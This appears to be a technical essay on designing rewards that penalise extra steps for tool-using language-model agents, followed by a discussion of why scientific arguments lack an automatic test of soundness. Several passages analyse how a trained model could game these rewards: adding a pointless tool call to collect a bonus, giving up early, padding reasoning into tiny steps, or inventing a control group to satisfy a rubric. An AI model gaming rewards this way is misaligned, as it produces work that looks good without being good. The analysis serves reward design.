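The ratio adjusts to the length of the task. The shortest solution to Sussman's puzzle takes six actions, so a ten-action solution scores 0.6. One unnecessary action lowers the score from 1 to 0.86 on a six-action problem, but only to 0.98 on a sixty-action one. However, computing the ratio requires already knowing a good plan. If actions have different costs, the same formula works with total cost in place of the number of actions.

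### When giving up pays

Suppose a task takes 30 steps whether the attempt succeeds or fails. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, the average reward for trying is the probability of success minus 0.60. Stopping at once scores 0, so trying is worthwhile only if success is more than 60% likely. A model that would solve half the problems averages −0.10 if it tries, so training teaches it to stop at once.

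Reducing the penalty to 0.002 per step lowers this threshold to a 6% chance of success. But with GRPO, a smaller penalty doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails. If four attempts fail after 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps, their advantages are +1.17, +0.65, −0.39 and −1.43 whether the penalty is 0.02 or 0.0002 per step, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The model learns to give up sooner, which on a hard problem means stopping before it has found anything useful.

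Ye and colleagues point out that subtracting a penalty for each step can't guarantee that every success outscores every failure. If success earns 1 and the penalty is 0.02 per step, a success in 60 steps scores −0.20, which is worse than giving up immediately.

### When a risky shortcut pays

The obvious remedy is to penalize steps only in successful attempts, with a reward of S × (1 − 0.02*n*). A failure then scores 0 regardless of length, so stopping early has no advantage. But the policy may still learn to prefer an unreliable shortcut. The table compares the average rewards of a 10-step plan that works half the time and a 30-step plan that works 90% of the time.

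| Reward | 10 steps, works 50% of the time | 30 steps, works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cost per step, charged only on success | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Discount factor | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Best-known cost / actual cost | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bonus paid only on success | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Penalty beyond a budget | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Applying the step penalty only to successful attempts makes the unreliable shortcut more attractive. The two plans tie under the plain step penalty because the shortcut is also penalized for the steps in its failed attempts, so removing that penalty puts the shortcut ahead. The bonus avoids this problem because it is small compared with the reward for success. It ranges from 0 to 0.2, so a policy can never gain by giving up more than a sixth of its successes.

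If failures are obvious and harmless, the shortcut may well be the better choice. The user can run the 10-step plan up to three times, which works 87.5% of the time and takes 17.5 steps on average, compared with 90% and 30 steps for the longer plan. Retrying doesn't help if a failed attempt uses up the only sample or sends an email to the wrong person.

### ASTRA: what happens without one side of the balance

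Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on questions that they had divided into subtasks with known answers. If a model solves *k* of *n* subtasks in *c* calls, its recall is *k*/*n* and its precision is *k*/*c*. The reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

reward = 2*k* / (*n* + *c*)

Training collapsed when either half of the reward was used alone. With only recall, the interactions grew longer and longer because an extra call could raise the score but never lower it, and the very long attempts made the updates unstable. With only precision, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later on. Solving one subtask in one call earns the same perfect precision as solving four in four calls, so continuing after an easy success can't raise the score.

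On BFCL Multi-Turn, a test of extended sequences of function calls, reinforcement learning with the F1 reward raised accuracy from 48.5% to 58.1% for the smaller model and from 52.1% to 64.3% for the larger one. The number of steps per subtask hardly changed, so the reward kept interactions from growing much longer but did not shorten them.

F1 can also give a complete attempt and a half-finished one the same score. Solving four of four subtasks in eight calls scores 8/12, or 0.67, and so does solving two of four in two calls (4/6). A model that has solved two subtasks in two calls therefore raises its score by finishing the other two only if that takes fewer than six more calls. If the user needs all four answers, the half-finished attempt is a failure, but F1 has no separate term for completion. An extra reward for completing everything, like the one VeRPO gives for passing every test,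 would break the tie.

### A budget with slack

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, had the same problem with recall. They trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to use 20 simulated services, such as banking and calendars, and part of the reward was the share of required steps completed. To discourage unnecessary calls, they added a penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × (calls beyond the budget) / budget

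The budget is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up, so a four-call task has a budget of six. The penalty for exceeding it has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward. In the four-call task, the seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more of the four steps raises it by 0.125. On these two terms alone, an extra call is worth making if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of completing a missing step. Calls within the budget are not penalized, so the penalty gives the model no reason to quit early.

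The slack seems to matter. These are scores for Qwen3-4B on BFCL Multi-Turn, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and on T-Eval, which tests separate tool-use skills:

| Penalty | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Budget without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

A budget without slack did worse than no penalty on two of the three benchmarks. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that such a budget punishes legitimate exploration on complex tasks. However, the BFCL score is also sensitive to other choices. It fell by 6.4 points when they generated the training data with a different model, about as much as when they removed the slack. They don't report how many calls the models made, so it is unclear how much the slack reduced efficiency.

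### ToolCUA: paying for a short path only after success

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a desktop computer. It can click and type, or call a tool that does several steps' work at once, such as changing a whole column of a spreadsheet. Besides the usual rewards for format and accuracy, a successful attempt can earn two bonuses:

- It earns 0.4 for appropriate tool use, which means at least one tool call on tasks labelled as suited to tools and none on other tasks.
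- It earns 0.2 times a path score that compares its number of steps *s* with the group's average *a*. The path score is 1 + (*a* − *s*)/*a* for a shorter attempt and exp(−(*s* − *a*)/(30 − *a*)) for a longer one, where 30 is the maximum number of steps.

If the average is 15 steps, successes in 10, 15 and 30 steps earn path bonuses of 0.27, 0.20 and 0.07. These differences are small compared with the reward for success. If success earns 1 and the format and tool terms are left out, the 10-step plan that works half the time averages 0.63 and the reliable 30-step plan averages 0.97.

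The tool bonus is easier to exploit. A single tool call earns it, so a model that would succeed anyway could add a pointless call, lose about 0.01 of its path bonus and gain 0.4.

On OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark of desktop tasks, accuracy rose from 28.2% for the original model to 46.9%, while the average number of steps fell from 19.3 to 14.9. Much of the accuracy gain came from earlier stages of training, which had raised it to 38.1% before the model trained with these bonuses. In a run without them, accuracy ended about 7 percentage points lower after 20 training steps, and the attempts didn't become steadily shorter. That run removed both bonuses, so we can't tell how much the path score contributed.

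### Learning the fewest calls from earlier successes

Many questions have no reference solution to set a budget from. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each question has a minimum number of tool calls that a given model needs to answer it. A model that already knows the answer needs no searches, while another may need two. The paper's method, OTC, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a score for making fewer calls.

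One version of OTC is for PPO, an older training method that doesn't compare several attempts at the same question. For *m* tool calls and a constant *c*, its economy score is cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *c*)). With *c* = 4, the score is 1 for no calls, 0.87 for one, 0.71 for two and 0.59 for three. The version for GRPO estimates the minimum number of calls as the fewest used in any correct attempt, and lowers the estimate if a later attempt succeeds with fewer.

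*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a similar record and gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks exponentially with each call above the recorded minimum. It made 39.6% fewer searches than a leading search model at comparable accuracy, but it also adds written advice drawn from earlier attempts to the prompt, so the bonus may explain only part of the reduction.

A lucky guess can spoil a record of the fewest searches needed for a correct answer. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing an answer without searching, about a third of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct guess. The minimum then becomes zero, and a careful attempt with two searches looks wasteful from then on. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of record and treats it as stable because it can only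 fall, but this also means it never recovers from a lucky guess.

Other researchers have tested OTC, with mixed results. In the table, the mathematics and search results come from Li and colleagues, who compared OTC with training for accuracy alone. The GAIA results come from Ye and colleagues, who compared OTC with the untrained model.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
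| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.5B | 77.8% → 74.0% | 2.1 → 1.3 |
| MATH500 | 7B | 82.2% → 81.0% | 2.2 → 1.5 |
| Natural Questions (search) | 3B | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 7B | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.1 → 1.0 |
| GAIA | 9B | 40.2% → 40.6% | 8.3 → 5.0 |
| GAIA | 27B | 51.3% → 52.1% | 10.7 → 5.6 |

Accuracy fell on mathematics, where the tool was a Python interpreter, but rose on search questions, perhaps because unnecessary searches add irrelevant text. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), which tested the checking of scientific claims, adding OTC's economy term also raised accuracy, by 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points on two benchmarks, while tool calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% loss of accuracy for OTC, but its comparison allowed OTC three calls per problem and the other methods one.

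The GAIA result for the 27-billion-parameter model comes from partway through training. After step 300, the model almost stopped using tools, averaging 0.01 calls per attempt. When the model makes no calls in any of a group's attempts, it can't learn from that group that a call would have helped.

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO to prevent this. They set each question's budget before training, by having a language model reduce a known successful attempt to its essential steps. A success is worth 1, and a failure earns less than a third of that, depending on how much of the necessary evidence it found. CARE-PO then multiplies this value by

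1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − *u*))

Here *u* is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus penalties for repeated calls and missing evidence, and γ sets how steeply the reward falls as *u* grows. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and every success scores higher than every failure. CARE-PO also adds the known successful attempt to each group, so that the group has at least one attempt that used tools.

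That guarantee applies to single attempts, not to average reward. With γ = 1, a success earns 1.23 if it uses half the budget and 0.62 if it uses twice the budget. Ignoring the credit for failures, a policy that switched from the slower approach to the faster one could therefore succeed half as often and still earn about the same average reward.

A tag in the prompt selects low or high effort, and training penalizes each call more heavily for low effort. The results on GAIA were good.

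| Model | Untrained | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

More than half of the 9B model's saving at low effort came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which gave wrong answers. Much of the waste was therefore in failed attempts, and a reward that penalizes extra steps only in successful attempts would not have directly discouraged it.

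### Fixed weights, Pareto ranking and late penalties

Most of these rewards set in advance how much accuracy counts relative to economy, meaning taking fewer steps. Li and colleagues object that a fixed weighted sum can't reach every compromise between the two. Suppose three policies score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and economy. No choice of weights makes the balanced policy the best. But choosing at random between the other two for each request would average 0.5 on both scores, so the objection matters only if users wouldn't accept a model that is thorough on some requests and hasty on others.

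Their method, ParetoPO, starts with a weighted sum whose scale changes during training, then switches to ranking the attempts in each group. One attempt dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1, those dominated only by rank 1 get rank 2, and so on. A weighted sum settles the order within each rank. Here is an example in which the recorded minimum is one call, with weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for economy:

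| Attempt | Weighted sum | Pareto rank | ParetoPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 calls | 0.84 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, 1 call | 0.40 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right, 4 calls | 0.69 | 2 | 1.0 |

The fast wrong answer gets a higher advantage than the right answer that took four calls. The wrong answer used the fewest calls, so no attempt dominates it, but the right answer that took two calls dominates the one that took four. A weighted sum that gives accuracy more weight than economy prevents this error.

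Pareto ranking nevertheless performed slightly better. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter model on search questions:

| Training | MATH500 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full ParetoPO | 80.0%, 0.9 calls | 48.0%, 0.9 calls |
| Fixed weighting in the first stage | 79.1%, 0.9 calls | 47.3%, 0.9 calls |
| Ordinary GRPO advantages instead of ranking | 77.0%, 1.0 calls | 46.9%, 1.0 calls |

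With ranking, the model solves 15 more of the 500 problems in MATH500. The developer still has to choose weights for accuracy and economy. With 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for economy, the MATH500 score fell to 71.5%, with 0.6 calls per problem. The score stayed between 78% and 80% for every tested accuracy weight from 0.4 to 0.8, so the choice doesn't need to be precise.

Another option is to let the model learn to solve problems first and penalize extra calls later. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, do this separately for each problem. They multiply the reward of a correct attempt by

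*d* + (1 − *d*) × exp(−excess calls)

where *d* is the share of attempts at the problem that failed. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, a correct attempt with two excess calls keeps 89% of its reward. If 14 succeed, it keeps only 24%. The penalty is therefore weak early in training and on hard problems, when the model still needs to explore. At least two attempts in each group must also do without tools, which helps show whether the problem requires them.

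Without this adjustment to the reward, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 39.0% of HotpotQA questions exactly correctly, down from 42.5%, and made 3.5 calls per question, up from 2.0. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6% with almost no change in calls. Very large penalties also reduced accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't test the same penalty at full strength from the start, so the experiment shows the value of the whole adjustment but not of the delay alone.

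### Deriving the weight from an acceptable loss

A designer can set the penalty per step by deciding how much success probability to give up to save a given number of steps. If saving 20 steps is worth losing at most 2 percentage points, the penalty is 0.02/20 = 0.001 per step, and a 30-step task is worth trying if success is more than 3% likely. By the same calculation, a penalty of 0.02 per step implies giving up 40 percentage points to save 20 steps, which few designers would knowingly accept.

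For other rewards, the designer can choose two plans that should score the same and solve for the weight. The table shows this calculation for a 30-step plan that works 90% of the time and a 10-step plan that works 88% of the time.

| Reward | Condition for a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S − *cn* | 0.90 − 30*c* = 0.88 − 10*c* | *c* = 0.001 |
| S × (1 − *cn*) | 0.90 × (1 − 30*c*) = 0.88 × (1 − 10*c*) | *c* = 0.0011 |
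| S × γⁿ | 0.90 × γ³⁰ = 0.88 × γ¹⁰ | γ = 0.9989 |
| S × (1 + *b*(1 − *n*/50)) | 0.90 × (1 + 0.4*b*) = 0.88 × (1 + 0.8*b*) | *b* = 0.058 |

Prices can also determine the penalty per call. If a correct answer is worth $5 and a call costs one cent, the penalty should be 0.002 times the reward for a correct answer.

Evaluation scores can also hide this kind of trade-off. Ye and colleagues summarize each model by its success rate times (1 − calls/20). For their 9B model at low effort, saving one call raises this score about as much as a 2.4-percentage-point increase in success rate. They therefore base their main conclusions on accuracy and calls separately.

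GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within a group can override the weight chosen for the step penalty. When every attempt in a group succeeds, their rewards differ only by the number of steps, and the division scales up those differences so that even a tiny penalty affects training as strongly as a large one. Removing the division avoids this, and so does penalizing only steps beyond a generous limit, if all the attempts stay within it.

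### Does pressure for economy remove useful checks?

A penalty for each step encourages the model to skip checks that rarely find errors. If a result is right 99% of the time, a one-step check that catches every error raises the success rate by one percentage point. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.02 per step, that check lowers the expected reward by 0.01. The drop in accuracy from skipping it would be hard to see on a benchmark, but the errors could be expensive in a laboratory.

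There is little direct evidence that this happens. The closest is Ye and colleagues' analysis of the calls that their 9B model stopped making at low effort. A model judge classed 58% of these calls as repeats, 20% as adding no new information and 21% as necessary, or about one necessary call per question. The second category includes checking a result that the model has already confirmed, so some useful checks may have been classed as adding nothing.

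The model's accuracy on GAIA hardly changed, which suggests that many of the lost calls didn't affect the answer. On four other sets of questions, most of which needed only two pieces of information, its accuracy fell at both effort levels. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model skipping necessary calls, because such questions prompt few unnecessary ones. They didn't separate checks from other necessary calls. A direct test would be to plant errors in some search results and measure whether a model catches fewer of them after training with a step penalty.

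## Why is there no agreed test of a correct scientific argument?

A model that skips a useful check may still reach a true conclusion, but readers have less reason to believe the conclusion. This matters more in research than on a benchmark, because the answer to a research question isn't known yet and readers must judge the conclusion by the argument alone.

Suppose a model is asked whether a drug speeds recovery from colds. It cites a study in which 100 people took the drug and 80 of them were well within a week, and concludes that the drug works. The conclusion happens to be true, because only 70 of the 100 would have recovered that quickly without the drug. But nobody knows this, because the study had no control group of similar patients who didn't take the drug. If the patients had milder colds, they might have had an 80% chance of recovering within a week without treatment. A study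 of a useless drug would then probably have given much the same result, and the model could have made the same argument for that drug.

Evidence supports a conclusion if that evidence would be less likely to appear if the conclusion were false. The model's argument contains no reason to think its evidence meets this condition.

### What a proof checker can certify

Mathematicians have a test of a correct argument that scientists lack. In a deductive proof, the conclusion must be true if the starting assumptions are, so a reader can check each step separately. A proof written in the programming language Lean is explicit enough for a program to check every step.

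On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its Claude models that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space (a space with length and angle that can have infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself. The answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof that passed three separate checking programs and relied on only three standard axioms.

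The auditors also had to confirm that the formal statement matched the question mathematicians had asked, which a proof checker can't do. In the 1980s, mathematicians had found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class, so a loose definition could have made an old result look new. To rule this out, the auditors traced the definitions back to Lean's standard mathematical library. When they removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, the proof no longer passed.

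In two preprints from 2023, Per Enflo and Charles Neville had argued that the answer was yes. The checked proof shows that both preprints are wrong, even if nobody has found the mistakes. This kind of check also works on proofs far too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis at 17.4 million lines of Lean.

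A scientific conclusion, by contrast, goes beyond its evidence. The cold study covered only 100 people, but its conclusion is about everyone who will ever catch a cold. New information can therefore undo the argument even if every sentence in it remains true, whereas adding an assumption to a valid proof never makes it invalid. For example, learning that 80% of similar untreated patients also recover within a week would destroy the case for the drug.

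### Six tests, two arguments

A good test should reject the argument from the uncontrolled study even though its conclusion is true. It should also accept a well-supported argument whose conclusion turns out to be false. For example, a large trial might randomly assign patients to a placebo or a drug that doesn't work, and by chance noticeably more of the treated patients might recover. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one in forty trials of a useless drug will wrongly show a benefit.

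| Test | No control group, drug works | Well-run trial, drug doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion matches a reference | Pass | Fail |
| Each inference is valid | Fail | Fail |
| The cited evidence exists and says what the argument claims | Pass | Pass |
| The argument excludes rival explanations | Fail | Pass, apart from a small risk of chance |
| Experts accept it | Probably fail | Probably pass |
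| Later observations bear it out | Pass | Fail |

Comparing each conclusion with a reference answer misjudges both arguments, and using that comparison as a reward would reinforce leaving out the control group. Checking the conclusions against later observations has the same fault, and those observations may take years to arrive.

Deductive validity is too strict a test, because almost no argument from a sample to a general claim passes it. It is also too easy to satisfy, because a model can make an argument valid just by adding a premise. The premise "At most 70% of these patients would have recovered without the drug" makes the inference about the 100 patients valid, but the study gives no reason to believe it.

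Checking the cited evidence would catch an invented study or a misreported figure. The argument from the cold study would pass this check, because the study exists and 80 of its 100 patients did recover. The check also would not reveal that the model had left out a study with the opposite result.

The fourth test comes closest to measuring support, because it involves considering what else could have produced the evidence. It reveals the missing control group, since natural recovery explains the result equally well. Even with a control group, chance could still be a reasonable explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 treated patients recovered, compared with 70 of 100 untreated ones. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large would still appear in about one in ten such comparisons. The test also depends on someone listing the right alternative explanations.

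Experts are good at listing them, which is why their judgement gets both arguments right in the table. Their acceptance is evidence that an argument is sound, but it doesn't make the argument sound. Experts may share a blind spot, and they often disagree about new work. They can also misjudge proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof of a conjecture he had helped to pose. The proof turned out to be fallacious. An AI system found a correct proof in 2026, which came with a complete version in Lean. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) then explained the main ideas for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. When experts disagree about a drug, scientists have no equivalent of the Lean version to settle the question.

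### Why the list of rivals is never complete

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that the difficulty is one of logic as well as effort. His main example is Léon Foucault's experiment on light. Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory implied the opposite. Foucault found that light is slower in water, which seemed to prove the wave theory.

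Duhem made two objections. First, Newton's prediction depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles as well as on the particle hypothesis, so the experiment showed only that at least one of these was wrong. Second, refuting the particle theory wouldn't prove the wave theory, because light might be something else. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could be an electromagnetic disturbance. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but Duhem wrote that a physicist is "never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions".

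Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine which theory to accept, or which assumption to give up when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same explanation and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a different theory of gravity, general relativity.

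A verifier that graded the form of the reasoning would have given both arguments the same score. A verifier that checked the conclusions against later observations would have rewarded the argument for Neptune, even though that argument relied on a theory that turned out to be false.

Quine (1951), in *Two dogmas of empiricism*, extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that our beliefs are tested against experience as a group, so "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough of our other beliefs. If a controlled trial of the cold drug found no benefit, its defenders could say that the tablets had lost their strength, that the patients hadn't taken them, or that the control group had milder colds. Such excuses are sometimes correct, and the trial's result can't show whether these are.

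The philosopher Larry Laudan objects that although logic alone may leave many responses open, ordinary standards of good reasoning rule most of them out (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) attributes the strong version of the underdetermination thesis to "an impoverished account of induction".

These are good objections to the idea that evidence never favours one theory over another. But a verifier would need to apply those ordinary standards, and nobody has written them down as rules a program could follow. Quine mentions simplicity and a preference for changing as few beliefs as possible. Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* studies choices between theories that fit the evidence equally well, because these choices reveal which non-empirical values scientists apply. Scientists can share such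 values and still disagree about how much each should count in a particular case.

### The rule behind the inference

An argument also relies on general rules that it may not state. In *The Uses of Argument*, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin calls such a rule a warrant, because it authorizes the step from the data to the claim. In one of his examples, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British subject, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how firmly the claim follows, and a rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* describes one further part, the backing, which is the reason to trust the warrant (in Harry's case, the law on nationality).

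| Part | In the argument about colds |
|---|---|
| Data | 80 of 100 patients recovered within a week of taking the drug |
| Claim | The drug speeds recovery |
| Warrant | If most patients recover soon after a treatment, the treatment helped |
| Backing | Knowledge of how the illness develops without treatment |
| Qualifier | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless most of them would have recovered anyway |

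The model's output contained only the data and the claim. The argument fails because most people recover from a cold without treatment, which is easy to see once the warrant is explicit. But the same warrant works well for rabies, which almost always kills once symptoms appear. If 80 of 100 patients with symptoms recovered after a new treatment, the study would be strong evidence that the treatment works, even without a control group.

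A verifier therefore needs enough knowledge of the disease to judge the warrant, and can't rely on a fixed rule such as "reject any causal claim from a study without a control group". Toulmin's model helps a grader find the assumption that needs checking, but checking it still takes expertise in the subject.

### Can probability supply the score?

Evidence doesn't have to prove a conclusion in order to support it. On any theory of confirmation, according to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, evidence can make one theory more probable than its rivals. Bayes' theorem expresses this as a number, which seems to be just what partial credit needs:

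odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The odds before the evidence come from the prior, which is how probable the claim seemed at the start. The two probabilities in the fraction are the likelihoods, and the fraction measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the drug raises the share of patients who recover within a week by 10 percentage points, and the alternative is that it has no effect. The likelihoods depend on how many patients would recover without the drug. If 70% would, the expected recovery rate is 80% under the claim and 70% under the alternative. If 80% would, the expected rates are 90% and 80%. The table shows what the observed 80 recoveries out of 100 imply in each case.

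| | 70% recover without the drug | 80% recover without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the result, claim compared with alternative | 13 to 1 in favour | 85 to 1 against |
| Probability of the claim, starting from 50% | 93% | 1% |
| Probability of the claim, starting from 10% | 59% | 0.1% |

The same result strongly supports the claim under one assumption and nearly rules it out under the other. A control group would help by providing evidence about which assumption is right. For example, 70 recoveries among 100 untreated patients would be about 17 times as likely with a true recovery rate of 70% as with one of 80%.

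Disagreement about priors shrinks as evidence accumulates, provided people agree on the likelihoods. After three independent results that each favour the claim by 13 to 1, someone who started at 50% would be at 99.95%, and someone who started at 1% would be at 96%. If people disagree about the likelihoods, more evidence can widen their disagreement about the claim. For example, if two readers hold firmly to 70% and 80% as the recovery rate without the drug, each further uncontrolled study with 80 recoveries would move their conclusions further apart.

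The calculation also simplified what it means for the claim to be false. The drug might have a smaller effect, or the researchers might have picked patients who were already getting better. To calculate the second likelihood properly, a verifier would need to give a probability to every such alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how to do this, so the calculation does not solve Duhem's problem.

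Bayesian scoring is still useful when there are few alternatives and data on how often each one produces a given result, as with many medical tests. For most scientific arguments, the score would depend heavily on who chose the inputs.

### Why an average of step scores can mislead

Even with a reliable probability for each step, a verifier would have to combine the probabilities correctly. If a conclusion needs all ten steps of an argument, and each step is independently sound with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten are sound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A second argument has three independent lines of support, each sound with probability 0.5, and any one of them would be enough. The probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

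| Argument | Average score | Product of the scores | Lowest score | Probability that the support holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, all needed | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Three lines, any one enough | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.875 |

Averaging the scores or taking the lowest one ranks the two arguments in the wrong order. Multiplying the scores gives the right answer for the ten-step argument but gives three weak lines of support a lower score than one. If both arguments were attempts at the same problem, GRPO with an average score would make the model more likely to produce the weaker one.

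Averaging also rewards padding. If the model adds ten trivial steps that are certainly sound to the ten-step argument, the average rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the probability that the support holds stays at 0.35. A related problem arose with VPPO, when the policy learned to split its reasoning into tiny steps.

A better score would follow the structure of the argument. The verifier would record which claims depend on which, multiply probabilities where a conclusion needs several independent steps, and use the "at least one" calculation where any one of several independent lines of support would be enough. It would also have to check whether the lines are independent. If all three rely on the same dataset, and that dataset has a 30% chance of being faulty, the probability that at least one line holds can't exceed 0.7. If each line is still sound half the time overall, and the lines are independent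 of each other when the data are good, that probability is 0.68.

This kind of dependence is hard to detect, even among the checks themselves. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific questions without known answers. A model writes both solutions and ways of checking them, and a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. He and colleagues warn that checks with correlated errors can agree with each other without telling good solutions from bad ones, so they reward the model for writing diverse checks. Diversity should help, but two checks can look different and still share a false assumption. A single language model also decides whether each solution passes each check, which could be another source of correlated errors.

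The probability that an argument supports its conclusion also differs from the probability that the conclusion is true. In the cold drug example, the drug works even though the argument for it fails.

### What a program can check now

Automatic checks cover only part of the data used to train models on scientific reasoning. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted about a million science questions by whether a fixed procedure could check the answer. About 461,000 passed because their answers were numbers, formulas or multiple-choice options. The other 545,000 were open-ended. Even for the "verifiable" questions, the procedure checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

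Some parts of an argument are checkable even when the argument as a whole isn't:

| Part | What a program can do | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Repeat the arithmetic or the significance test | Whether it was the right calculation |
| Code | Run it again on the same data and compare the output | Whether the analysis suits the question |
| Citations | Find the source and look for the quoted figure | Whether the source is reliable and relevant |
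| Consistency with data | Compare a claim with the records supplied | Whether another explanation fits the same records |

The argument about colds would pass all four checks. A program could also search the cited study for a control group, which would catch this mistake. But it couldn't easily determine whether the control patients were similar enough to the treated ones, and it would wrongly reject the rabies study. Judging whether a comparison is fair, which rival explanations are serious and how far a result applies to other people takes knowledge of the subject. Rubrics and model judges are meant to supply that knowledge.

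In training, the automatic checks are more useful for deciding when to withhold the reward than for adding points. A wrong calculation or an invented citation is a good reason to withhold it. But six accurate citations make an argument no better than two would if none of them shows what would have happened without the drug.

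## How well do rubrics, model judges and later outcomes stand in for such a test?

A rubric lists what a good answer to a specific question should contain and the mistakes it should avoid. This supplies some of the subject knowledge that automatic checks lack. An expert or a strong language model writes the rubric, and during training a model judge decides which items apply to each attempt.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

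A common formula, which Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, use for scientific questions, gives desirable features positive weights and mistakes negative ones:

reward = (sum of the weights of all items that apply) / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to the range 0 to 1

Clipping turns any negative score into 0. The upper limit has no effect when mistakes only subtract points, because no answer can earn more than the sum of the positive weights.

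Here is a rubric for the question of whether a drug speeds recovery from colds:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reports the recovery rate correctly | 2 |
| Compares it with the rate among similar untreated patients | 5 |
| Considers whether chance could explain the difference | 2 |
| States which patients the result applies to | 1 |
| Mistake: treats recovery after treatment as proof that the treatment worked | −4 |

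The positive weights add up to 10, so the rewards are:

| Answer | Sum of weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| The argument from the study without a control group | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| The same argument, with remarks on chance and on which patients it covers | 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1 | 0.1 |
| An argument from a controlled study that ignores chance | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 0.8 |
| An argument that meets every item but invents the control group | 10 | 1 |

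The rubric detects the missing control group, which the automatic checks on calculations, code and citations could not. But the answer in the last row gets full marks, because this judge checks what the answer contains, not whether it is true. If all the other attempts in a group score 0, GRPO reinforces the third row's broken argument, with its two sensible remarks, as strongly as it would a perfect answer.

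### Research plans and rubrics taken from papers

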